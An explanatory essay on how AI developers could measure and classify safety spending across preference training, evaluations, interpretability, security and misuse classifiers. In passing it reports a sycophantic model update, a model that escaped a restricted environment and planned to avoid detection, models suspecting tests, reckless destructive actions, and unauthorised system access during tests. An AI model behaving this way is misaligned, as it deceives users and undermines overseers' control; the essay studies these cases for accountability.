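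This is good evidence that training for approval can make a model less safe, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from the new reward. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier evidence that some kinds of sycophancy grow after RLHF as mostly observational. The earlier studies also often couldn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm that optimises it. The paper proposes a change to preference training that prevents the increase, so a company might use one form of preference training to correct the harm done by another.

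A company that counted all its preference training as safety work would have included the April update in its safety total. The inclusive rule excludes work that makes a model less safe, but the company would have learned only after the release that the update had done so. The main-purpose rule handles this case better because it classifies an update meant to please users as product work from the start. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI added afterwards are much easier to classify as safety work, even though users also benefit from a less flattering assistant.

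### Post-training now includes much more than preferences

Preference training is one part of post-training. Another is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems and programming. Software checks the model's answer or runs its code, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of attempt that succeeded. No one has to say which answer they prefer, and the usual aim is a more capable model.

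Wilhelm (2026) says in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning for reasoning and planning. He divides its compute into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the results, and recommends that researchers report how much went to each. That would make their papers easier to compare, but it wouldn't show how much was for safety, because a developer can use all three steps to train a model to solve algebra problems or to refuse to help a poisoner.

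Small experiments suggest that it can be best to spend a large share of a training budget on reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best way to divide fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. That model is thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, so the percentages may not apply to commercial models. The share may also stop rising at larger budgets. In the theoretical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share.

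Even so, the range shows how a company could overstate its safety spending by using post-training as a proxy for it. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run and raises reinforcement learning from 5% to 32% of the cost. If it counts all reinforcement learning as safety, its reported safety spending rises from $5 million to $32 million, even if the extra $27 million went entirely to maths and programming.

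Evidence about real companies is more limited. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of three companies' research compute spending that went to the final training of released models, including both pretraining and post-training. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax over periods covering parts of 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A safety share based only on final training runs would therefore miss most research spending, including failed attempts at safer training. Denain and Wu don't separate post-training from pretraining or safety from capability, and they note that companies rarely disclose how they use their compute.

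A company could find it hard to make that split even with its own records. OpenAI has described using several reward signals in reinforcement learning, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. If one answer to a medical question earns rewards for accuracy, tact and caution, the money spent on computing that answer serves all three aims. The company can record how much weight it gave each reward, but those weights determine what the model learns and don't measure how much was spent on each aim.

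### One run under every rule

The rules are easier to compare on a training run with two separate datasets, like Anthropic's in 2022. A hypothetical company trains an assistant on 100,000 comparisons, 80% about helpfulness and 20% about harmlessness. It pays $40 for each helpfulness comparison and $90 for each harmlessness comparison, because these take specialists longer. The helpfulness data costs $3.2 million, the harmlessness data costs $1.8 million, and training on both costs another $5 million, for a total of $10 million.

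The extra-cost method needs two more assumptions: that training without the harmlessness data would cost $4.5 million instead of $5 million, and that customers would refuse to buy an assistant with less than three-quarters of the harmlessness training.

| Rule | Counted as safety | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | $10 million | The run makes the assistant safer |
| Main-purpose | $0 | Most of the run is about helpfulness |
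| Apportionment by number of comparisons | $2 million | 20% of the total cost |
| Apportionment by what each part cost | $2.8 million | The harmlessness comparisons and 20% of the training |
| Extra cost compared with a purely helpful assistant | $2.3 million | $1.8 million for comparisons and $0.5 million for training |
| Extra cost compared with the cheapest assistant that would sell | About $0.6 million | The last quarter of the $2.3 million |
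| Strict | $0 | The run also makes the assistant more capable |

The two zeros depend on treating the run as a single project. If the company lists collecting harmlessness comparisons separately, $1.8 million counts under the main-purpose rule. It probably counts under the strict rule too, since those comparisons teach the assistant what to avoid and do little to make it more capable.

The 20% of the data that makes the assistant harmless may still be very good for business. If the critics of RLHF research were right that earlier chatbots failed because they said controversial things, this data could matter more to sales than much of the other 80%. The strict rule doesn't account for this benefit, because a product can become easier to sell without becoming more capable. Only the extra-cost method with a commercial baseline excludes spending that customers would have demanded anyway.

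Commercial value is a poor reason to exclude the harmlessness data from a measure of how much safety work the company does, as it is for any safety work that customers want. In this example, that measure would be between $2 million and $2.8 million. Commercial value does justify excluding most of the data from a measure of what the company does beyond its commercial interest, which would be about $0.6 million. Counting the full $10 million is hard to defend under either measure, because the company could have bought the 80,000 helpfulness comparisons without any interest in safety.

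None of these amounts measures how much safer the assistant became. In Anthropic's experiments with mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, the performance of large reward models changed steeply near the all-helpfulness and all-harmlessness ends and much less in between. The first few thousand harmlessness comparisons may therefore do far more good than the last few thousand, although each costs the same. Bai and colleagues also used helpfulness data alone to train a detector to recognize ordinary requests, and it could pick out many harmful requests because they looked unusual. Adding ten harmful examples improved it considerably. Data that a company bought to make its assistant helpful can also help protect the public, and splitting the cost by the label on each comparison would leave out this benefit.

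Apportionment, like the extra-cost method, can reduce a company's counted safety spending when it finds a cheaper way to do the same work. If the company replaced its human harmlessness judgments with a model that applied written principles, as in *Constitutional AI*, it might cut the $1.8 million to $200,000. The apportioned amount would fall from $2.8 million to $1.2 million, even if the new assistant refused the same requests. A company that makes such a change should report the number of comparisons and the results of its safety tests alongside the cost.

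## Evaluations and interpretability: research that informs both safety and capability

A team that tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack also learns how well the model writes software, which is useful to the developer's product managers. How to classify spending on evaluations and interpretability therefore depends partly on whether measuring or understanding a capability helps advance it.

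### The steps of a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model's abilities to severe harm. METR found that the most common threat models in developers' safety policies are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Testers then design tasks, draw out the model's best performance (elicitation), compare the result with a threshold and decide what to do.

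| Step | Example for biological weapons | Closest equivalent in product testing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A novice uses a model's advice to make a known pathogen | None |
| Tasks | Biology questions, and trials of how much the model helps novices | Sample jobs from customers |
| Elicitation | Testers try different tools and instructions | Tuning the product to perform well |
| Threshold | The model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021 | A minimum quality for release |
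| Decision | Add safeguards, delay the release or stop development | Release, improve or cancel the product |

The threshold in the table is OpenAI's, and the tasks are among those Anthropic used to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

Elicitation is the step that most resembles product work. It often involves improving the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it do things like search files and run code. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems in one coding test with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. A safety team has good reason to look for the better scaffold, because testing with only the early one would have badly underestimated the model. A customer who wants bugs fixed would also prefer the better scaffold.

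Safety and capability evaluations overlap more for some dangers than for others. Tests of hacking and AI research have more commercial value than most tests of help with biological weapons, because many customers pay for help with software and few have a legitimate use for step-by-step help with a pathogen.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI built a coding test for safety that became a standard way to advertise models. The original SWE-bench gave a model real problem reports from public software projects and checked whether its code fixed them. OpenAI used it to track whether models could act autonomously, one of the risks in its Preparedness Framework at the time.

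Many SWE-bench problems were unfair because their descriptions were too vague or their tests rejected correct fixes. One test required the model's code to display an exact warning that the problem report never mentioned. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that these faults made models look less capable than they were, which is a dangerous error in a safety test.

OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and in August 2024 it and the benchmark's creators released a set of 500 good ones. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. OpenAI found that scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests that the increase did not come only from the new set being easier.

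Other developers soon adopted the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it a standard metric in frontier model releases, and Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) describes SWE-bench as a benchmark that "the labs love to list". Meanwhile, the test's original role became less clear. By December 2025, autonomy was no longer one of the three risk categories that OpenAI tracked under its framework, although the company still considered coding ability important to it.

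In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found that at least 59.4% had serious faults. For some tasks, every frontier model it tested could also reproduce the original fix or exact problem details, so the models had seen those tasks in training. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the test. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

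It's hard to tell whether SWE-bench Verified sped up AI progress. A shared score gives developers a target, and the 500 checked problems let engineers quickly see whether a change to a model helped. But customers already gave developers a strong reason to improve coding, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the test. Its history is good evidence that it was used commercially, but only weak evidence that it made models more capable.

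### What evaluations cost

OpenAI described how much checking went into SWE-bench Verified but not what it cost. Three developers reviewed each of the 1,699 problems, for a total of 5,097 reviews. At $100 an hour, the reviews would have cost about $510,000 if each took one hour and about $1.5 million if each took three. These estimates leave out the work of OpenAI's own engineers, who labelled the first 50 problems, trained the reviewers and helped build new software for running the test.

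The 2026 audit was smaller but more thorough. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, which OpenAI had chosen by looking at 64 runs of o3. If each run covered all 500 problems, that would be 32,000 attempts.

Other evaluations rely more on computing power. Anthropic's main test of how Claude Mythos Preview behaves was an automated audit of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a* of an unofficial summary of the model's system card, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. A safety share measured in compute would count those sessions but miss nearly all the work of OpenAI's 93 developers.

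The costs also recur, because models outgrow the tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its models, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research are saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. A developer then has to pay for harder tests or judge the risk with less evidence. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but the commentary describes the company as noticeably less confident than before.

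### Could the result have changed a decision?

One way to separate safety evaluations from marketing is to count a test's cost as safety spending only if some plausible result would change a safety decision. The developer would write down that decision, and the results that would change it, before running the test.

The cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview meet this standard. It solved every problem in the Cybench hacking exercises, and Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its cyber skills. According to *Overview*, from the same unofficial summary, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. A definition that counted only tests tied to a formal threshold might therefore have missed an evaluation that affected a release.

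Evaluations can also count as safety work when their results are reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. If a worse result would have delayed the release, the tests were safety work even though they changed nothing.

Some evaluations change a judgment about risk without affecting a release decision. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that conclusion and agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed from Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations. Those evaluations should count as safety spending if someone will use the risk assessment to decide on safeguards or future releases, which is the usual reason for writing one.

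This test is harder to apply to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI listed the benchmark as one of several measures of a "Medium" level of autonomy risk but announced no score that would change its plans. The company may have set one internally, but outsiders can confirm only that OpenAI had a safety purpose, not that any decision depended on the score.

The word "could" also leaves room for abuse. A company might promise to delay a release if a model scores above 90%, knowing that it will score about 30%. To prevent this, the company could publish a forecast before the test and count only tests with a reasonable chance of crossing the line. That minimum chance should be lower when more is at stake, since:

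expected benefit of a test = probability that it changes the decision × harm avoided if it does

A $1 million test with a 1% chance of preventing $500 million of harm has an expected benefit of $5 million, so it is worth running. A report should still count the test as $1 million of safety spending.

A single evaluation can affect both safety and commercial decisions. OpenAI describes accurate measurement as important for "sound deployment and safety decisions", and reports benchmark scores with each release to track its models' progress. The decision test shows that some of this work belongs in the safety total, but it doesn't determine how much.

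### Looking for hidden behaviour

As a model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these, known as features, that correspond to concepts such as deception. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a concept from activations. If a probe detects concealment when the model's written reasoning shows no sign of it, researchers have a reason to investigate but not proof, because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it. They can test for causation by strengthening or suppressing the pattern and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

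Anthropic used methods like these on Claude Mythos Preview. An early version escaped a restricted environment and then publicised how it did it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. In one case the model planned a "cleanup to avoid detection", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos*.

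Anthropic also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, another part of the unofficial summary, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. TechRadar reports them in 7.6% of interactions, probably from a different measurement. This matters for safety because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will seem safer than it is. Interpretability can help a developer decide how far to trust its other tests.

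In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's interpretability analysis indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. This is useful because teaching a model rules it already knows would probably do little good.

These findings partly answer a criticism by Potts, an interpretability researcher, who wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that he still had no clear example of interpretability making AI safer. He pointed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, where, as far as the public knows, people found and fixed the problem without interpretability. In the 2026 findings, researchers detected things that a model didn't reveal in its written reasoning. But the findings don't show that interpretability changed a release, since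 the stated reason for restricting Mythos Preview was its skill at cyberattacks.

If all research had to change a decision to count as safety work, most interpretability would probably not qualify today. Excluding it would be a mistake, because a method may need years of work before anyone can rely on it for a decision. Christiano's standard for work on RLHF fits early research better: researchers should explain which important failure their work addresses.

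### How a study of language models led to H3

The best-documented capability spillover from interpretability began with induction heads. These parts of a Transformer, the design behind most language models, continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears later, an induction head makes "Potter" a more likely next word. Researchers at Anthropic argued that this ability explains most of how Transformers learn from examples in a prompt.

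In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this work to improve the state space model, a rival to the Transformer. A Transformer compares every word in a text with every other word, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation. With a state space model, the computation only slightly more than doubles. But state space models were worse at language, and the researchers wanted to know why.

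"Hungry Hungry Hippos" turned the job of an induction head into a small test, in which a model had to recall the item that had followed a special symbol earlier in a sequence. Transformers scored 100%. Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%, and random guessing would score 5%. The researchers then designed a new component, H3, to supply the missing abilities, and it also scored 100%. One part of H3 remembers recent items, another stores information over the whole sequence, and multiplying their outputs lets the model compare items.

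They next trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, where lower is better:

| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces, an earlier state space model | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

On its own, H3 closed most of the gap between the earlier design and the Transformer. A version of H3 with two attention layers, the parts of a Transformer that compare words, beat the Transformer by 1.0, and the researchers scaled this version up to 2.7 billion parameters. But the earlier design with two attention layers already beat the Transformer by 0.8, so replacing it with H3 added only 0.2 to the improvement.

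The larger models also generated text 2.4 times as fast as Transformers. That gain came from how state space models process text and from faster algorithms, not from induction heads. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of such designs, credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap in language modelling. It also says that later programs descend directly from the faster software Fu and colleagues wrote. A company attributing H3's benefits to interpretability research would have to exclude that software.

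Potts gives a longer list of spillovers, including a leading image classifier in 2013 and a later improvement to vision Transformers. He also mentions better ways of representing the position of each word, which helped make today's very long prompts possible. That gain is much bigger than H3's, but Potts calls the work behind it interpretability only "in a broad sense". Engineers do similar analysis whenever they try to work out why a model fails. A company that counted all such analysis as interpretability, and all interpretability as safety, could report much of its ordinary capability research as safety spending.

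### Training models with interpretability

More recent work uses interpretability to train models directly, so the link to capability is closer. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used it to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Their employer, Goodfire, is a company that develops and applies interpretability. The method had four stages:

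1. Probes read a model's activations to find claims in its answers that are probably false.
2. The model decides whether to keep, retract or correct each of these claims.
3. Other probes, which read a frozen copy of the original model, judge whether the response fixed the problem.
4. Reinforcement learning makes good responses more likely.

The team trained its probes on judgments from a larger model with web search. Using the probes then cost about one-ninetieth as much per response as asking the larger model. The complete system made Gemma-3-12B-IT, a small language model from Google, 58% less likely to hallucinate while preserving its performance on standard tests.

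Most of that reduction depended on checking answers while the model was in use. The trained model's lower tendency to hallucinate accounted for only 10 of the 58 percentage points. Correcting false claims accounted for 13, and the influence of those corrections on what the model wrote next accounted for 35. The results are therefore better evidence for a monitoring system than for a new way to make models more capable. But the researchers present cheap rewards as useful for many goals that are hard to check automatically, so later versions might produce larger capability gains.

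Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* sets out the larger ambition of using interpretability to control what models learn. For example, a model trained on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate learns to talk like a pirate as well as to do maths. If interpretability could separate the two, engineers could keep the maths and discard the pirate talk. Goodfire expects the same approach to align models with human intentions, which would reduce risk, and to let them learn more from each example, which would advance capability.

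Using interpretability in training could also make it less useful for safety. Developers want to use it as an independent check, but a model might learn to satisfy a probe without changing the behaviour the probe is supposed to detect. Goodfire suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another, and reports that its hallucination probes still worked after long training. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the company that developed the method, and hallucinations are probably easier to check for than deception.

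The documented spillovers are modest so far. H3 did improve one kind of model, and the work on hallucinations used a small model whose general performance held steady. But the public record is probably incomplete, because companies have little reason to publish discoveries that give them an advantage. Past spillovers may also be a poor guide to future ones if more teams use interpretability to train models as well as to study them.

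### Classifying by intent, use or effect

The five rules treat this work quite differently:

| Rule | Evaluations | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | The full cost of any test that reduces risk, even if it also serves marketing | The full cost of research that makes AI safer, even if it also improves models |
| Main-purpose | Tests mainly for safety decisions count in full, and tests mainly for comparing products count for nothing | A search for hidden deception counts, and research mainly to improve training does not |
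| Apportionment | Split by a measure such as the number of runs for each purpose | Split by researchers' time, or by a fixed convention for basic research |
| Extra-cost | Only what exceeds the product testing that the company would do anyway | All research that the company would not fund for commercial reasons |
| Strict | Excludes tests that help engineers improve the model by more than a minimal amount | Excludes research that contributes more than minimally to better models |

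People often count interpretability as safety work without asking how it is used. Anthropic listed interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of the safety work in its 6% figure. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, graded nine AI companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute credited their interpretability research as an effort towards existential safety.

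A whole field, such as interpretability, is too broad a category for classifying spending. In 2026 Goodfire published work on how models react to safety tests, but also on 4.2 million genetic variants and on discovering new materials. The genetics and materials work may be valuable without making AI safer, yet a funder that counted all its support for Goodfire as AI safety spending would include it.

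The same project can be classified differently depending on whether the accountant looks at intent, use or effect. OpenAI intended SWE-bench Verified to measure a risk, which makes it safety work by intent, but developers mostly used it to compare products, which makes it largely commercial by use. Its effect on capability is unknown, so the strict rule can't reliably classify it. In the case of induction heads, the original researchers wanted to explain Transformers, Fu and colleagues used the explanation to build a competitor to them, and the eventual gain was small.

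An annual report can classify the cost of building a test by the purpose the company recorded in advance, since the test's later uses and effects are still unknown. Each later run is a separate expense with its own purpose. OpenAI could count the cost of the 5,097 reviews in 2024 as safety spending and the cost of a 2025 run for a product announcement as marketing.

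## Security, misuse safeguards and content moderation: costs a company would bear anyway

A company would pay for many of the security measures on its models just to protect its own property. Under the extra-cost method, the cost of a measure counts as safety spending only if the company would not have paid it out of self-interest or to comply with the law.

### Whom each level of security should stop

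For *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and senior staff at AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based on which attackers each level should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

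| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication and a log of who has had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
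| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights that are not serving customers |

Companies have always had a commercial reason to secure their models, as RAND acknowledges. Someone who steals a model avoids nearly all the cost of training it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

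Self-interest easily explains SL1 and SL2, which are mostly good practice for any company that has computers. It probably explains most of SL3 too, because industrial spies and angry employees threaten any business with valuable secrets. But commercial companies often leave state attackers out of their security planning, and defending against them costs much more. At SL4, companies also have to give up a good deal of productivity and convenience. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a standard for that level, appeared in May 2026.

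One could therefore draw the line above SL3 and count only the cost of resisting states. But the experts disagreed about what that takes. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, in which case a company that reached SL3 for selfish reasons has already protected the public at no extra cost. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states, in which case a company could spend heavily on SL5 and report all of it as safety spending without stopping those states.

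A company may also have commercial reasons to guard against theft by a state, for instance if it fears that the state would pass a stolen model to a domestic rival. Companies may have the same mix of motives for protecting their training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that leaks of these methods could erode technological leads and, in some cases, make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain.

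### One security budget, three baselines

Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year on security. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. The last three columns show estimates of what the company would spend if it had no interest in public safety, under three assumptions about what it would protect itself against.

| Item | Actual cost | Ordinary theft only | Also insiders and industrial spies | Also states that steal for commercial gain |
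|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard computer security | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Tighter control of staff access to weights | 50 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Isolated storage and special hardware | 80 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Keeping the company's own models contained | 30 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **200** | **55** | **100** | **150** |
| **Extra cost, counted as safety** | | **145** | **100** | **50** |

The safety portion ranges from 25% to 72.5% of the same budget. The baseline that includes insiders and industrial spies seems the most reasonable for a developer whose models are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, because leaving such an asset open to its own staff would be careless. The baseline for states is harder to settle because it depends on what the company's executives fear, and they have an incentive to say they fear only ordinary thieves.

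An accountant could partly check their claim by estimating what protection is worth to the company itself:

value to the company = fall in the yearly chance of theft × the company's own loss from a theft

Suppose a $200 million security budget reduces the chance of theft from 5% to 1% a year. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion in lost profits, the protection is worth $40 million a year to the company, and the other $160 million is hard to explain by self-interest. If a theft would cost $5 billion, the protection is worth $200 million, and self-interest explains the entire budget. If only the spending beyond self-interest counts as safety spending, a company whose models became more valuable would report less of it for the same security. The chance of theft is also a guess, especially for theft by states, on which experts disagree widely.

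The security budget also leaves out the working time that staff lose to security rules. If 1,000 researchers who each cost $500,000 a year lose 2% of their time to stricter access rules, the company loses $10 million a year. That loss counts toward the extra cost of safety if the company wrote the rules to resist attacks by states. RAND found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that greatly reduce productivity and collaboration, so a company that accepts them may be giving up more for safety than its security budget shows.

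A reader can't judge from any of this how well the weights are protected. An independent tester's assessment of which security level the company has reached is more useful for that.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), roughly 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

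If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, the company moved 37.5 staff-years of work. It didn't say how many engineers worked on each of the three subjects. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* described the engineers as seconded "to focus primarily on security", which could lead a reader to count nearly all of the 37.5 staff-years as security work.

Of these costs, security has the strongest claim to be counted as safety spending. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists it as one of four priorities, alongside safeguards, alignment and policy, and defines it as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models. The engineers' work also had a purpose that an ordinary software company hardly needs. Anthropic now worries that its own models could hack their way out of its systems, in addition to worrying that thieves could get in. As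 a result of the spring effort, its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for a thief to send the weights out and for a model to reach the internet on its own.

Privacy and reliability are not among the roadmap's four priorities, and both have obvious commercial value. Meta keeps a separate total for privacy spending, which its *2025 Responsible Business Practices Report* (2025) puts at $8 billion. An AI developer could do the same. Reliability work should also stay out of the safety total, except where it preserves people's ability to stop a model.

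If 90 of the 150 engineers worked on security, 40 on reliability and 20 on privacy, security would account for 22.5 of the 37.5 staff-years. Even this split would be a little artificial, because some of the work served two purposes. For example, the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and closing one of those accounts may have protected both.

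The extra-cost method might remove some of the 22.5 years as well. Anthropic gave several reasons for the effort, including that its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Even a company with no concern for the public would want to protect such a model, but it might not have stopped most work on new features to do so. The revenue Anthropic gave up by stopping that work could be a larger safety cost than the engineers' salaries.

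The effort was large, but it missed an important weakness. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The tests ran in another organisation's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, but concedes that the spring work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The earliest incident happened in April, the month the effort began, and nobody noticed it for roughly three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. The engineers' time was still security work and a report should count it, but the number of engineers does not mean that the company had covered its main risks.

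### Classifiers that run on every request

A data centre needs about the same number of guards whether one million or two million people use the model it runs. But a safeguard classifier checks every request, and each answer as the main model produces it. Each check takes computing power, so the cost rises with the number of users even if nobody improves the classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that classifiers designed to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers estimated this by applying costs per input and output token to a random sample of real queries. The classifiers also made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, which affects customers but doesn't appear in computing costs.

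A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared an implementation of the earlier system with three newer ones. Paid testers tried to get past each system, and the researchers counted the serious weaknesses the testers found.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Real queries refused |
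|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a stronger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The first improvement made the classifiers more expensive to run, and the next two made them much cheaper. Most of the final saving came from the probe, which reads activations that the main model already computes. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Only about 5.5% of real traffic went on to the stronger classifier. The probe grew out of interpretability research, so that research has reduced the cost of running a safeguard.

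Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system needs roughly 1% as much computing as serving Claude Opus 4.0. The earlier 23.7% figure comes from a different model, so the two are only roughly comparable, but the 1% is consistent with the table because 3.5% of 23.7% is a little under 1%.

The evidence that protection improved is weaker than the evidence that costs fell. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the earlier system, and only one weakness in 198,000 queries to the final system. At the earlier rate, they would have expected to find about 3.7 in 198,000 queries, with a roughly 12% chance of finding at most one. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the testers' questions and rewards during the testing. Overall, the evidence suggests that the cheaper system protects about as well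 as the earlier one, and probably better.

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on running its models for customers and $50 million on other safety work. If its classifiers add 23.7% to the cost of running the models, its safety spending is $73.7 million. Switching to classifiers that add 1% cuts that total by nearly a third, to $51 million, although users are at least as safe. If traffic then doubles, spending on classifiers doubles to $2 million without making any conversation safer. A regulator who required a minimum share of spending to go to safety would give the company a reason to keep the more expensive classifiers.

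There is a good case for counting the whole running cost of classifiers like these as safety spending. They bring the company little commercial benefit, because few customers want help with a nerve agent and wrongful refusals annoy customers. They do help the company avoid scandal and lawsuits, but that would probably justify a cheaper filter than one that adds almost a quarter to the cost of every answer. The case is weaker for a classifier that blocks spam or insults, because customers and advertisers would demand one.

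Spending also doesn't show how much of the traffic the classifiers check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Even if the company had reported the full cost of protecting its other users during that period, the figure would not have revealed this gap. It would help to publish the share of traffic that the classifiers screen and how often testers get past them.

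### Work that the law requires

A company follows many safety rules because the law requires it to. One could argue that the work of complying shouldn't count as safety spending, since it isn't evidence of the company's own priorities. The baseline in the extra-cost method would then include everything the law requires.

Under that baseline, if a company voluntarily spends $30 million a year on dangerous-capability evaluations and a new law makes them compulsory, its extra cost falls to zero when the law takes effect, even though the same people run the same tests. A company that successfully campaigned for the law would lower its own safety share. Environmental statisticians do nearly the opposite when they treat a law's stated purpose as evidence that an expense is environmental.

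It can also be hard to tell which work is compulsory. Anthropic's page about its voluntary commitments puts its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, under the same heading as its Frontier Compliance Framework. If one evaluation satisfies both, spending records won't show how much of its cost was voluntary.

Legally required work should therefore count in a measure of how much safety work a company does, but not in a measure of how much it does by choice. A company could make both measures possible by reporting how much of its spending it considers compulsory and naming the law that requires it. Legislators could then also see what their rules cost.

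### Is content moderation AI safety?

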